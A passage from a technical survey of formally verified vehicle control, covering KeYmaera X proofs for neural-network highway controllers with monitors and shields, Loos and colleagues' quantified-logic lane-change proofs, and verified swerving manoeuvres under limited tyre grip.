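where o marks the other car and t_e is the time at which the ego car's controller last ran. The second line lets a round skip that controller if fewer than T seconds have passed. This supplies the behaviour that the earlier two-car program left out when a braking lead car comes to rest. The step "limit" sets a car's acceleration to zero if it is braking at a standstill or accelerating at top speed.

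The ego car's controller picks any acceleration and keeps it if a safety condition holds. Otherwise the car brakes at a rate of at least B_min if it is behind the other car, and accelerates at a rate of at least A_min if it is ahead.

When the ego car is behind, the condition is the earlier safe-distance condition for cars with unequal brakes (B_min for the ego car, B_max for the other), except that it uses the acceleration a that the controller has chosen instead of the maximum. The extra distance is therefore (a/B_min + 1)(aT²/2 + v_e·T). With the ego car at 100 km/h and the other at 80 km/h, as before, and with T = 0.5 seconds, B_min = 4 and B_max = 6 metres per second squared, the required gap is 76.5 metres if the ego car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, 69.2 metres if it holds its speed, and 55.3 metres if it brakes at B_min.

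The formula needs correcting in two cases. If the car brakes harder than B_min, the extra distance is negative, but the harder braking may end at any moment, so the condition counts only braking at B_min. If the car will stop within the cycle, the condition uses its actual stopping point.

The condition for an ego car that is ahead comes from a change of viewpoint. To an observer travelling at the top speed V, both cars drift backwards, and a car that reaches V has come to rest. "Stopping" now means accelerating to V, and the worst the other car can do is accelerate at A_max. If both cars accelerate from now on, the ego car stays clear when the gap exceeds

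(V − v_e)²/(2A_min) − (V − v_o)²/(2A_max).

With V at 130 km/h and both accelerations at 2 metres per second squared, an ego car at 100 km/h needs a gap of 9.6 metres to a follower at 110 km/h. The two-car program's assumption about the overtaken driver is no longer needed, because the follower may now drive as recklessly as its engine allows. However, the ego car can hardly ever slow down. To stand still ahead of a car doing 130 km/h, it would need a gap of 326 metres.

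Prebet, Teuber and Platzer proved two theorems in KeYmaera X, one with the ego car in front and one with it behind. Both theorems assume that the fallback action can avoid a crash from the starting state and that the ego car's controller runs first. The loop invariant is the controller's safety condition with T replaced by T + t_e − t, the time left before the controller must run again. This replacement works because a decision made at the start of a cycle has to be safe only until the next one.

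Neither theorem covers having one car ahead and another behind at the same time. The two fallbacks then conflict, because the controller would brake for the car ahead and accelerate for the car behind.

### One proof, three uses

The theorems are about a controller that picks from a continuous range of accelerations, but the network produces three numbers, and the largest decides whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. So the researchers wrote a second controller program with three outputs and proved in KeYmaera X that it *refines* the original, meaning that the original can do everything the new one can. The safety theorem therefore also holds for the new controller.

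They then applied ModelPlex, a method that turns a proved controller program into a formula relating the values before a decision to the values after it. The proof covers any decision that satisfies the formula. When the ego car is behind another, braking always satisfies it, holding the speed does if the gap leaves room for a cycle at constant speed, and accelerating does if the gap leaves room for a cycle at full throttle. The prover took about 105 seconds to simplify this formula to the network's inputs and outputs and prove the short version equivalent, which was longer than any of the safety proofs took.

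The formula can serve as a *monitor* that checks each action while the car drives and replaces a failing one with the fallback, here braking. A *shield* uses the same formula to remove the unsafe actions first, and the network then takes the remaining action it ranks highest. If the network ranks accelerating highest but that is unsafe, the car may therefore hold its speed under a shield, whereas a monitor would make it brake. Both methods treat the network as a black box.

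One can also verify the network itself before anyone deploys it. The method comes from Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their specification for the network is

invariant → monitor formula,

for every input and the output that the network computes from it. Suppose that a network meets this specification and that the invariant holds when it makes a decision. Its action then passes the monitor, so by the dL proof the invariant still holds at the next decision, and so on for ever. The verifier only has to analyse single decisions, yet the result covers a trip of any length. Inputs outside the invariant don't matter, because the car never reaches them.

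Efficient neural network verifiers accept only linear constraints, but the formula for stopping distance contains v². Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that splits a polynomial question into linear ones and uses exact reasoning to discard false alarms. The lead car in their car-following example drives at constant speed, so the highway study is the harder test.

### Where the simulator and the specification disagree

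The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification, in which the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. So a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 accelerates to 15 when given the "brake" action. The researchers switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained a new network with two layers of 256 units.

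This network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives, according to the talk that accompanied the study. The verifier then ran for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network violates the specification. Simulations started from representative points in those regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the number of crashes rose to 3,593.

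Much of this is due to the simulator's traffic. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula devised to study congestion, and hardly ever brake hard. The simulator also gives the ego car its full braking force at all times, although the specification guarantees only B_min. It seems to start drives from a small part of the permitted states. In a second test environment, the front car made emergency stops and the ego car could brake only at B_min. The results for 1,000 drives, all starting inside the invariant, were as follows.

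| Environment | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default traffic | no crashes, reward 17.63 | no crashes, reward 16.72 | no crashes, reward 17.63 |
| Front car brakes hard | 99.6% crashed, reward 5.44 | no crashes, reward 16.47 | no crashes, reward 16.47 |

The reward is the score the network was trained to maximize. The monitor lowers it slightly in ordinary traffic, but the shield does not. Both safeguards involved compromises. The monitor was a Python version without the verified compilation that the original method offers. The shield should check only while the traffic behaves as the dL model predicts, but the simulator differed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most situations. So the researchers made it check only whether the state lay inside the invariant, and they loosened the speed limits in that check because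 the simulator sometimes produced speeds below zero or above V.

They also tried to train a better network. At least 80 per cent of its training drives began inside the invariant, and in each control round there was a 15 per cent chance that a car started an emergency stop. To make verification easier, they cut the network to two layers of 16 units and assumed that the brakes always deliver 5 metres per second squared. The network had no crashes in 1,000 drives with hard-braking traffic. Verification, now with up to four cars ahead, took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 in hard-braking traffic. These counts come from a search for failures, so they are not crash rates and do not show that the second network was worse than the first.

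Some of these crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 of the default cases and 40 of the hard-braking ones, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop from the start. These crashes came from the simulator's use of Euler approximation, which moves each car for a whole time step at the speed it had when the step began, so a braking car travels too far. At ten steps a second, the error is 1.5 metres for a car braking from 30 metres per second and 1 metre for one braking from 20, so when the faster car is behind, the simulated gap ends up half a metre too small. With shorter steps these crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

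Prebet, Teuber and Platzer conclude that highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. They concede that a mismatch between the simulator and the dL model does not by itself show which is wrong, and that they could have built a different model to fit the simulator's actions. They chose to follow the written specification instead, but many projects don't have one.

### Five variants of an industrial safety controller

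Three years earlier, Selvaraj and colleagues had studied a similar design without a network, working with the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact. Their feature keeps a car in its lane at up to 100 km/h. A *nominal controller*, which could be any algorithm, requests an acceleration, and a small *safety controller* passes the request on or replaces it with full braking. Another component supplies a critical position and a critical speed that the car must not exceed at or beyond that position. Only the safety controller needs a proof, and they proved five variants of it in KeYmaera X.

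| Variant | Test for accepting a request | Critical speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | enough room even if the car accelerates fully for one cycle | zero |
| 2 | as variant 1 | any |
| 3 | enough room for the acceleration requested | zero |
| 4 | as variant 3 | any |
| 5 | the braking needed later stays below a threshold | zero |

For the car at the stop line, variant 1 needs 54.35 metres regardless of the request, while variant 3 lets the car hold its speed until the distance is 50 metres. KeYmaera X also proved, for all parameter values, that variant 3 never intervenes earlier than variants 1 and 5.

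Variant 3 also had the problem that the highway model avoids with its stopping case. Suppose a car travelling at 1 metre per second brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, in a one-second cycle. It stops after half a second, having covered 0.25 metres. The obvious formula applies the braking for the full second, as though the car reversed to where it began. With full braking of 5 metres per second squared, it gives a required distance of 0.1 metres. If the critical position is 0.2 metres ahead, the formula allows a request that takes the car past it. The proof fails until the modeller treats stopping within a cycle as a separate case. However, the faulty formula passes if the model checks the car only at the end of complete cycles.

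The proofs also revealed assumptions, which Selvaraj and colleagues rewrote as requirements for other components. The nominal controller must keep its requests within fixed bounds. The component that supplies the critical position must never place it closer than the car's braking distance, which sets a minimum range for the sensors. The actuators must deliver exactly the acceleration requested, without delay, which real ones don't do. Because the model excludes rolling backwards, the guarantee doesn't hold on steep, slippery roads. Variant 5 also assumes that the nominal controller never brakes harder than the safety controller can.

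The model contains a critical position that may change every cycle, but no moving lead car. Covering a lead car would require a separate proof that the component computes this position correctly, for example from the lead car's stopping point. The highway model includes both cars' motion, so it doesn't need this separate proof.

### What a lane change would add

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer could prove their two theorems separately because cars in one lane cannot pass each other, so whichever car starts ahead stays ahead. The network's specification also fixes every car's sideways position and speed at zero. Their slides describe the two-car problem as the core question even for several lanes, which is partly right. The invariant for a lane change requires the car to be safely behind, safely ahead or clear sideways, and their theorems correspond to the first two. They do not cover the third,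 or prove that the car can move from one alternative to the next.

The harder problem is that the car may have no safe fallback. Suppose the ego car straddles the line at 100 km/h, with a car at 80 km/h 60 metres ahead in its old lane and a car at 130 km/h 20 metres behind in the new one. With the braking, acceleration and cycle time used above, the condition for the car ahead requires the ego car to brake, since even holding its speed would need a gap of 69.2 metres. The condition for the car behind requires it to accelerate, because holding its speed would need a gap of 21.5 metres. Each condition permits some action, but no action satisfies both. A proof would have to keep the car out of such states, add steering back as a fallback, or make the car behind responsible for braking, as the two-car program did.

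In the same case study, a tested shield still allowed a crash. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, puts a rule-based shield around the supplied networks on one and three lanes. Without the shield, there were 210 crashes in 400 drives, 200 of them by networks trained to crash. With it, there was one crash in 800 drives. That crash happened on three lanes with one decision per second, when the network could see only the four nearest cars ahead and the car in its own lane came into view too late.

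The shield switches off while the car is changing lanes. It treats the lane to the right as free if it sees no car ahead there, and it receives no information about cars behind. It also has no sideways safety distance, since the case study gives no limit on sideways acceleration. The model checker established that the rules fire when they should, for example that the car slows whenever the gap is too short, but collisions were examined only in simulation.

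A verified network for lane changes would need inputs for the cars behind, outputs for steering, and a specification with more cars and more either-or conditions. The computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its size, which is why Prebet, Teuber and Platzer shrank their single-lane network to 16 units a layer. Selvaraj and colleagues name lane changes as a possible extension and decisions that combine steering and braking as future work. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a project that aims for a certifiable automatic lane change.

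## Cars entering a lane, with a proof for any number of vehicles

A car astride the line between two lanes can be left with no safe action if a slow car is ahead in its old lane and a fast one is closing in from behind in the new lane. One remedy is to make every car responsible for the gap in front of it, and to let a car enter a lane only where there is already enough room. Loos and colleagues proved in 2011 that these two rules prevent collisions on a straight highway with any number of cars and lanes. They proved the result first for two cars in one lane, then for any number of cars in the lane, then with cars entering and leaving it, and finally for several lanes side by side.

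### Why small groups are not enough

A proof that a lane change is safe for the three or four nearest cars does not show that it is safe when other cars change lanes at the same time. Suppose that, to let a car in, the car ahead of the gap speeds up and the car behind it slows down. This works for those three cars. But if two cars move into the same lane at once, one just in front of a car M and one just behind it, the rule requires M to slow down for the first and speed up for the second. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (Platzer, 2012) gives a similar example with overlapping groups of four cars, where each group is safe when considered alone.

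Describing every car separately in dL does not work either. Each car has its own variables for position, speed and acceleration, so one can prove a theorem about five cars but not about n cars, and the number of cars cannot change during the drive. Choosing a large fixed number such as 100 does not solve the problem, because the computation needed by most verification methods grows at least exponentially with the number of participants.

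### A logic for all cars at once

Quantified differential dynamic logic (QdL) replaces the variable x with x(i), the position of car i, so that one statement can act on every car. For example, ∀i a(i) := −B makes all cars brake at the same instant, and

∀i (x(i)′ = v(i), v(i)′ = a(i))

moves them all together, however many there are. Each car also has an existence bit E(i), which is 1 while the car is on the road and 0 otherwise. A car joins the traffic when the program sets its bit to 1. In the programs below, "every car" means every car whose bit is 1.

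To prove a claim about all cars, the prover picks arbitrary cars, assumes only what holds for every car, and treats their positions and speeds as ordinary numbers. If the arithmetic holds for two such cars, it holds for every pair. Platzer proved that the rules of QdL are sound and that they are complete relative to quantified differential equations, which means that every true formula has a proof if we assume the true facts about such equations.

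His first example is a lane in which each car keeps its acceleration for ever while new cars keep appearing. To find out when this is safe, he tried to prove that cars starting at different positions never collide if they all brake. The attempt fails but yields a missing condition, that the car ahead must be at least as fast as the car behind. This is far stricter than requiring a stopping distance, because braking cars in that model can roll backwards for ever. If two cars brake equally, the gap between them changes at a constant rate, so even a slightly faster follower eventually hits the car ahead.

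A second example forbids reversing, lets each car switch between full throttle and full braking, and compares stopping points instead. Cars may travel at quite different speeds, but a stopped car without room to accelerate gets stuck, as in the Carnegie Mellon exercise. Because all cars share one differential equation, time then stops for every car, and the theorem holds only because there are no further runs. Loos and colleagues' controller avoids this by letting a stopped car stand still.

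### From two cars to a queue

In their model every car can count on braking at a rate b, and no car can brake harder than B. Car i is *safely behind* car j if

x(i) < x(j) and x(i) + v(i)²/(2b) < x(j) + v(j)²/(2B).

This is the earlier stopping-point condition for cars with unequal brakes. By the two-car theorem, a follower that starts safely behind the lead car stays safely behind it.

Every car in the queue applies the two-car controller to the car directly ahead of it. The proof considers an arbitrary car and the one ahead of it. As with two cars, the controllers can run in any order, so the other cars don't affect the calculation and the two-car theorem applies to this pair. Since the pair was arbitrary, every car stays safely behind the one ahead of it.

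The proof then extends this to cars further ahead. If i is safely behind j, and j is safely behind k, then

x(i) + v(i)²/(2b) < x(j) + v(j)²/(2B) ≤ x(j) + v(j)²/(2b) < x(k) + v(k)²/(2B).

The middle step holds because b is at most B, so car j never stops in a shorter distance with weak brakes than with strong ones. Car i is therefore safely behind car k. Repeating the argument shows that car i is safely behind every car ahead of it, up to the stationary car modeled at the end of the lane.

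The proof rules out two dangers that don't exist with only two cars. The first is that the car ahead brakes while the car behind accelerates, squeezing the one in the middle. The car behind has to leave room for the middle car to brake, so the middle car can always stop. The second is that reaction delays add up along a line of closely spaced cars, as they do in some other models. Here each car allows for the car ahead braking at B at any moment, so it doesn't matter whether that car is reacting to something ten cars further on.

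The details of the controller appear only in the two-car proof, so an engineer who changes the controller has to redo that proof but can keep the argument for the queue.

### The condition for entering

The next model lets cars enter and leave the lane. With T again as the longest time between decisions, its program is, in outline,

```
( ( n := *; ?(E(n) = 1); E(n) := 0 )*;
  ( n := *; ?(E(n) = 0); E(n) := 1; ?Fits(n) )*;
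  every car's controller;
  t := 0;
  { every car moves, t′ = 1 & every v(i) ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*
```

In the first line any number of cars leave, and in the second any number enter. Fits(n) requires that the entering car n is safely behind the car ahead of it, and that the car behind it is safely behind n. The entering car has to check only these two neighbours, since safety with respect to the other cars follows from the chain of inequalities. Leaving needs no condition, because by the same chain the car that was behind n is safely behind the car that was ahead of n.

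The condition accounts for differences in speed. Suppose the ego car enters at 100 km/h, with b = 4 and B = 6 metres per second squared. It needs a gap of 55.3 metres to a car ahead travelling at 80 km/h. The gap it needs behind it depends on the speed of the car following it.

| Speed of the car behind | Gap that Fits requires | Gap if that car may react half a second late |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | none | 14.5 m |
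| 100 km/h | 32.2 m | 53.4 m |
| 130 km/h | 98.7 m | 126.2 m |

The last column goes beyond Fits by including the safe-distance condition's extra term, for an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

The difference matters because every controller in the program runs straight after the entries, so the car behind detects the ego car the instant it arrives. On a real road, the ego car may arrive just after the car behind has taken a reading, and the car behind may then keep accelerating until its next reading. Loos and colleagues list asynchronous sensors as future work.

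Merging where a lane ends is a special case. Loos and Platzer treat a T-junction as two lanes, one of which stops at the junction, so its cars must move into the other. A car stopped at the junction may enter in front of a car travelling at 100 km/h only if the moving car is at least 96.5 metres away.

### Several lanes side by side

In the model of a whole highway, each car has one existence bit per lane, so a car straddling two lanes has two bits set to 1. A car must satisfy Fits in the new lane to start a lane change. The model also covers abandoned lane changes, because a car still present in its old lane can disappear from the new one unconditionally.

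Cars may enter from both sides at once. In the earlier example, M no longer has to make room for anyone. The car that enters in front has left M enough space to brake, and the car that enters behind can stop in time even if M brakes as hard as possible.

When two cars, one from the left and one from the right, head for the same gap, the program lets them enter one after another, even if no time passes between them. It therefore checks the second car against the first. Two real cars that check the gap at the same moment would both find it empty, so the theorem assumes a right-of-way rule or radio protocol that puts them in order. Proofs that use reserved road space treat claiming a gap as a separate step.

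The extension from one lane to many is the least detailed part of the proof. It relies on the controllers of different lanes being independent, which is clear as long as each car is in one lane. But a car straddling the line is in two lanes, and the controllers of both set its acceleration. The argument works if that acceleration must pass the safety test in both lanes, which braking always does. If the second lane's controller could overwrite the first's choice, a car with open road in its new lane could accelerate into a slower car in its old one. Loos and colleagues describe the controllers as running "at once", which suggests that the acceleration must pass both tests, but they do not discuss this case in their proof.

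### By hand and by machine

Although the paper's title ends in "Now Formally Verified", a computer checked only the first of its four theorems.

| Model | Proof by Loos and colleagues | Later proof in KeYmaeraD |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, one lane | checked in KeYmaera | as a case of the lane proof |
| Any fixed number of cars, one lane | on paper | as a case of the lane proof |
| Cars enter and leave one lane | on paper | checked, for a simplified model |
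| Any number of lanes | on paper | none |

The proofs on paper follow the rules of QdL, but KeYmaera could not check them because it handles only a fixed number of variables. Later in 2011, *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, by Renshaw, Loos and Platzer, presented KeYmaeraD, the first theorem prover for QdL. It can spread the arithmetic over several processors or computers and run alternative proof attempts in parallel. Parallel attempts help because irrelevant facts can slow the arithmetic more than a thousandfold. The user can start one attempt with all the facts and another with only those that seem relevant, and keep whichever finishes first.

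A proof in KeYmaeraD shows that any number of cars can drive in a lane, enter it and leave it without colliding. The proof script has about 400 lines and produces a proof tree of 1,134 nodes. On a laptop it ran in 40 seconds with one worker process and 33 seconds with two, including about 13 seconds to compile and load the script. KeYmaera had reportedly needed hundreds of manual interactions for just two cars.

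Their first version of the invariant left out x(i) < x(j), and KeYmaeraD accepted the proof. They then realised that this invariant did not obviously imply that the cars never collide. As the two-car program showed, stopping points can be in the right order while the cars are not. Adding the missing condition required only minimal changes to the script.

The published paper also misstated the proof rule for loops. As printed, the rule allowed assuming that anything true before the loop started was still true in every round, which can make false statements provable. KeYmaeraD used the correct rule, so the 2012 erratum did not change the result.

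The model in KeYmaeraD is simpler than the one on paper. Each car knows the position and speed of every car in the lane, and it either brakes fully, accelerates fully or stands still. All cars also brake at the same rate, which shortens the gap a car needs. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, with half a second between decisions and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If both brake at 6 metres per second squared, the follower needs a gap of 18.9 metres before it may accelerate. If the follower can only be sure of braking at 4 while the car ahead may brake at 6, it needs 53.4 metres. The machine-checked theorem for a whole lane does not cover this second, more realistic case.

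Some press reports exaggerated the results, according to the project's own web page, Symbolaris' *Case Study*.

### What the cars must know

The theorem assumes that each car receives accurate information about the position and speed of the car directly ahead at least every T seconds, by sensor or radio. Each car must also know which car is directly ahead in every lane it occupies. Loos and colleagues concede that this can be difficult with sensors alone, but consider it reasonable if all cars broadcast their positions and lanes. The cars need not announce their intentions, and they need no synchronised clocks because no controller uses the time. The model also assumes that all cars receive their updates simultaneously and that a chosen acceleration takes effect immediately.

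Radio messages get lost, so the choice of T matters. For the two cars at 100 km/h with unequal brakes, doubling T to one second raises the gap from 53.4 to 75.3 metres. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) combines the proof with a model of wireless communication. A longer T makes an update more likely to arrive but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime.

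### How much of an overtaking manoeuvre this covers

Pulling out and moving back both involve entering a lane, so the theorem covers the lengthways gaps in both, with any number of other cars. When the ego car moves back, the car behind it is the one it has just overtaken. In the proof, that car runs the same controller as all the others, so the theorem doesn't cover a human driver who reacts late or follows too closely.

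During the pass, the two cars are in different lanes and the theorem places no condition on them. It does not include sideways positions, so it cannot rule out a collision between cars that drift towards each other. It assumes that each car is registered in a lane before its first wheel crosses the line and stays registered there until its last wheel has left. The theorem does not address whether a car can steer that precisely, particularly on a bend or a slippery road.

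The theorem also does not guarantee that the ego car will complete the pass. If the driver being overtaken speeds up, the gap ahead of that car may never be long enough, and the ego car then has to stay in the passing lane or drop back. This is harmless on a highway where both lanes run in the same direction. On a two-lane country road, the ego car has to return before oncoming traffic arrives, which the model does not include.

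## Steering round an obstacle with limited tyre grip

The theorem about cars entering a lane does not establish that a car can steer the path a lane change requires. Tyres have limited grip, which steering and braking share. In *Formal Verification of Braking while Swerving in Automobiles*, Abhishek, Sood and Jeannin (2020) modelled this limit in dL and proved in KeYmaera X that a swerving car misses a stationary obstacle. In a companion paper, the same three University of Michigan researchers gave the car a realistic outline.

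### Sharing grip between braking and turning

Let μ be the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The tyres can accelerate the car by at most μg in any direction, so its lengthways and sideways accelerations have to satisfy

a_long² + a_lat² ≤ (μg)².

Engineers call this the *traction circle*. The Michigan group uses μ = 0.7 in a simulation, which limits acceleration to 6.86 metres per second squared.

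The car in the model always uses all of its grip, and an angle φ sets how that grip is split between braking and turning. The car brakes at rate p = μg cos φ and accelerates sideways at rate q = μg sin φ. At φ = 0 it brakes in a straight line, and at 90 degrees it turns without braking. The car can brake while losing little of its turning, since at 70 degrees it has 34 per cent of its full braking and still 94 per cent of its full turning.

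Let x be the distance along the road, y the distance towards the side to which the car swerves, and θ the angle through which it has turned. The model stores the sine and cosine of θ in two variables, s and c:

x′ = v·c, y′ = v·s, v′ = −p, s′ = c·q/v, c′ = −s·q/v.

The exact solution of these equations contains sines, cosines and logarithms. No algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that involves sines, and in 2020 KeYmaera X deliberately offered no way to write them. The two extra variables, s and c, therefore replace the sine and cosine. The sum s² + c² changes at rate 2s·cq/v − 2c·sq/v = 0, so it stays at 1, and the prover can use that fact without a definition of sine. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* instead avoids trigonometry by using coordinates that move with the car.

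### Braking while swerving, for a car without size

A car that keeps φ fixed follows a logarithmic spiral until it stops at a point F. With k = √(q² + 4p²) and starting speed v₀, the car begins at distance r₀ = v₀²/k from F. Once its speed has fallen to a fraction I of v₀, its distance from F is r₀·I², so at half speed it is a quarter as far away. It also swings round F through exactly the angle by which its heading has turned. The direction from F to the obstacle therefore determines the fraction I_obs that the car will have reached when it crosses that direction. The proved condition is

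r_obs > r₀·I_obs²,

where r_obs is the obstacle's distance from F. In other words, the car has to cut inside the obstacle. Both the car and the obstacle are points in this model.

The proof adds I as another variable, with I′ = −p·I/v. It then shows, without solving any differential equation, that v/I stays constant and that the car's position always satisfies the equation of the spiral.

KeYmaera X checked less of this than the theorem list suggests. The researchers stated the result once in ordinary coordinates and once in polar coordinates centred on F. In ordinary coordinates, the prover confirmed that the car avoids every obstacle outside the spiral, but the researchers proved by hand that the formula above describes those obstacles. As printed, that step fails for an obstacle exactly on the spiral, which satisfies the formula but not the definition of safety. In polar coordinates, the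 prover checked both steps, but the program contains only the distance, the speed and I, so the prover did not check the derivation of the spiral from the steering equations. In both versions, I_obs has to be computed outside the proof from the obstacle's measured position, because the calculation uses an exponential function.

The theorems do not mention friction. They hold for all positive p and q, and engineers need the traction circle only to work out which pairs of values a real car can achieve. If the road is more slippery than expected, the car leaves its path, although the theorems remain true. The group suggests a variable friction coefficient as a useful extension.

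They also concede that nobody would drive the whole spiral. From 100 km/h with φ at 70 degrees, the spiral ends 57 metres ahead and 78 metres to the side. When the car has slowed to 15 km/h, it would have to turn on a radius of 2.7 metres, which is too tight for an ordinary car.

### A rectangular car and an advised turn

Abhishek, Sood and Jeannin, in *Formal Verification of Swerving Maneuvers for Car Collision Avoidance*, drop the braking and give the car a length L and a width W. A collision avoidance system issues an *advisory*, which consists of a radius R and an angle θ_max below 90 degrees. The car turns on that radius until it has turned by θ_max, then drives straight on at the same speed. With c_min for the cosine of θ_max, the program is

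```
( { x′ = v·c, y′ = v·s, s′ = c·v/R, c′ = −s·v/R
    & t = 0 ∧ c ≥ c_min }
  ∪
  { x′ = v·c, y′ = v·s, t′ = 1 & c = c_min } )*
```

The point (x, y) is the middle of the rear axle, where a car without sideslip always moves in the direction it is facing. The model ignores the bodywork behind that axle, whose outer corner swings out slightly at the start of a turn. The swing is 4.3 centimetres for a Toyota Corolla on a radius of 10 metres, but it matters more for a bus.

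The car misses an obstacle at (x_o, y_o) as long as

|c(y_o − y) − s(x_o − x)| > W/2 **or** |c(x_o − x) + s(y_o − y) − L/2| > L/2.

This is the earlier either-or condition for parallel cars, measured in directions that rotate with the car. Safety requires this condition to hold at every position on the path. The first theorem shows that a car following the advisory stays on the path, so it never hits an obstacle that satisfies this definition. With x and y measured from the centre of the turn, the arc satisfies x = R·s and y = −R·c, and both sides of each equation change at the same rate.

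A computer in a car can't check infinitely many positions, so the second theorem replaces the definition with an equivalent formula. The front corner on the outside of the turn is the part of the car farthest from the centre. An obstacle ahead of the car and on the outside of the turn is safe during the arc if

x_o² + y_o² > (R + W/2)² + L².

If the obstacle lies beyond the point where that corner leaves its circle, it must also be clear of the line that the car's outer side then follows. KeYmaera X checked both theorems. The braking paper repeats them with a region on each side of the path, so an obstacle inside the turn counts as safe if the car's inner side passes outside it.

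The rectangle makes the arithmetic harder because the part of the car that would reach the obstacle first depends on where the obstacle is. The formula therefore needs four cases for the obstacle's forward distance, most of them with several alternatives. To derive the formula, the prover has to eliminate five variables that describe an arbitrary position on the path, while R, L, W, the angle and the obstacle's position remain symbols. The general algorithm is too slow with that many variables, so the researchers chose by hand which positions to substitute.

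They could not extend the braking theorem to a rectangular car. The spiral shrinks as the car slows, but the car stays the same size, so its corners do not follow spirals. Their paths combine the square of the speed with the sine of the speed's logarithm.

### Stopping or swerving at 100 km/h

Suppose a car 2 metres wide, with 4 metres from rear axle to front bumper, approaches a stationary car of the same width in its lane. The theorem treats the obstacle as a single point, but the path does not depend on the obstacle, so one can apply the theorem to every point of the stationary car's outline. The critical point is the rear corner on the side to which the moving car swerves.

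At 100 km/h and μ = 0.7, braking to a standstill takes v²/(2μg) = 56.2 metres. The tightest possible turn has a radius of v²/(μg) = 112.5 metres. The critical corner is 111.5 metres to the side of the turn's centre and, by the formula, must be at least 21.6 metres ahead of the ego car's rear axle. The gap in front of the bumper must therefore be at least 17.6 metres, less than a third of the stopping distance. The car has turned 8.9 degrees by then.

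| Speed and friction | Gap needed to stop | Gap needed to swerve clear |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, μ = 0.7 | 14.1 m | 7.3 m |
| 100 km/h, μ = 0.7 | 56.2 m | 17.6 m |
| 100 km/h, μ = 0.4 | 98.4 m | 24.3 m |
| 130 km/h, μ = 0.7 | 95.0 m | 23.9 m |

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while swerving distance grows roughly in proportion to speed. At 100 km/h, a half-second reaction time would add 13.9 metres to each distance. The swerve is also an emergency manoeuvre at the limit of the tyres' grip, and in the model the wheels reach their new angle instantly, which the group admits no car can do.

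The car's rotation accounts for a good part of the result. A real car's nose moves out before its rear axle does, so a rectangle that followed the same path without turning would need 21.1 metres.

Braking during the swerve saves distance only when the obstacle is very wide. To move 2 metres sideways, a point car needs 21.1 metres if it only turns and 21.3 metres if it also brakes, with φ at 70 degrees, though braking leaves it 7 km/h slower by the end of the swerve. To move 15 metres sideways, it needs 56.1 metres if it only turns, which is about its stopping distance, and 54.0 metres if it also brakes.

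### What a curve adds to a drift or a jump

In the two-car program, the ego car drifts sideways at a speed that the modeller picks. If that speed is 1 metre per second, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 55.6 metres to move 2 metres across, which is about its stopping distance. At the end of the swerve above, the car is moving sideways at 4.3 metres per second. With that figure, the car seems to be clear after 12.9 metres, and a controller that relied on this would pull out too late. No single figure is right for all speeds and road surfaces. The curved model derives the sideways motion from speed and grip.

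Some models do not represent sideways motion. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) numbers lane positions in steps of one half, so a car between lanes 1 and 2 is in lane 1.5. Like the highway model of Loos and colleagues, this model counts a car between two lanes as being in both, and it cannot show how much road a lane change takes.

### What overtaking still needs

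The Michigan theorems cover only the start of an overtaking manoeuvre. The obstacle in the model stands still, whereas a lead car moves and may brake. The advised path ends in a straight line at an angle to the road, and at 8.9 degrees and 100 km/h the car would cross a 3.5-metre lane in 0.8 seconds. The model also contains no other traffic.

De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020) go further on paper in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*. They add a second arc that straightens the car in the next lane, and let the lead car brake hard while the ego car swerves. At the limit of grip used above, two such arcs take 39.5 metres of road for a 3.5-metre lane. For passengers' comfort, they limit sideways acceleration to 2 metres per second squared, which increases the distance to 73.4 metres. Even so, swerving around a stationary object takes less road than comfortable braking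 at speeds above about 8 metres per second. They also derive a following distance for a whole queue in which any car may brake or swerve, which is up to 42 per cent shorter than the RSS distance at high speeds.

No theorem prover has checked these results, and the formula for the queue contains an error that such a check could catch. It lists the distance for braking behind a swerving car twice and omits the distance for swerving behind a braking car, which the proof needs. The assumptions also rule out overtaking. Cars cannot brake while swerving, the neighbouring lane must be free, and a car that has changed lanes never returns.

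Work on machine-checked proofs has mainly made the mathematics easier. In *Implicit Definitions with Differential Equations for KeYmaera X (System Description)*, Gallicchio, Tan and colleagues (2022) gave the prover sines, cosines and exponentials by defining each as the solution of a differential equation. This added about 170 lines to the prover's trusted core. Users can now state how I_obs depends on the obstacle's position, which Abhishek and colleagues could not do. Arithmetic with these functions is still undecidable, so the prover may need help with it.

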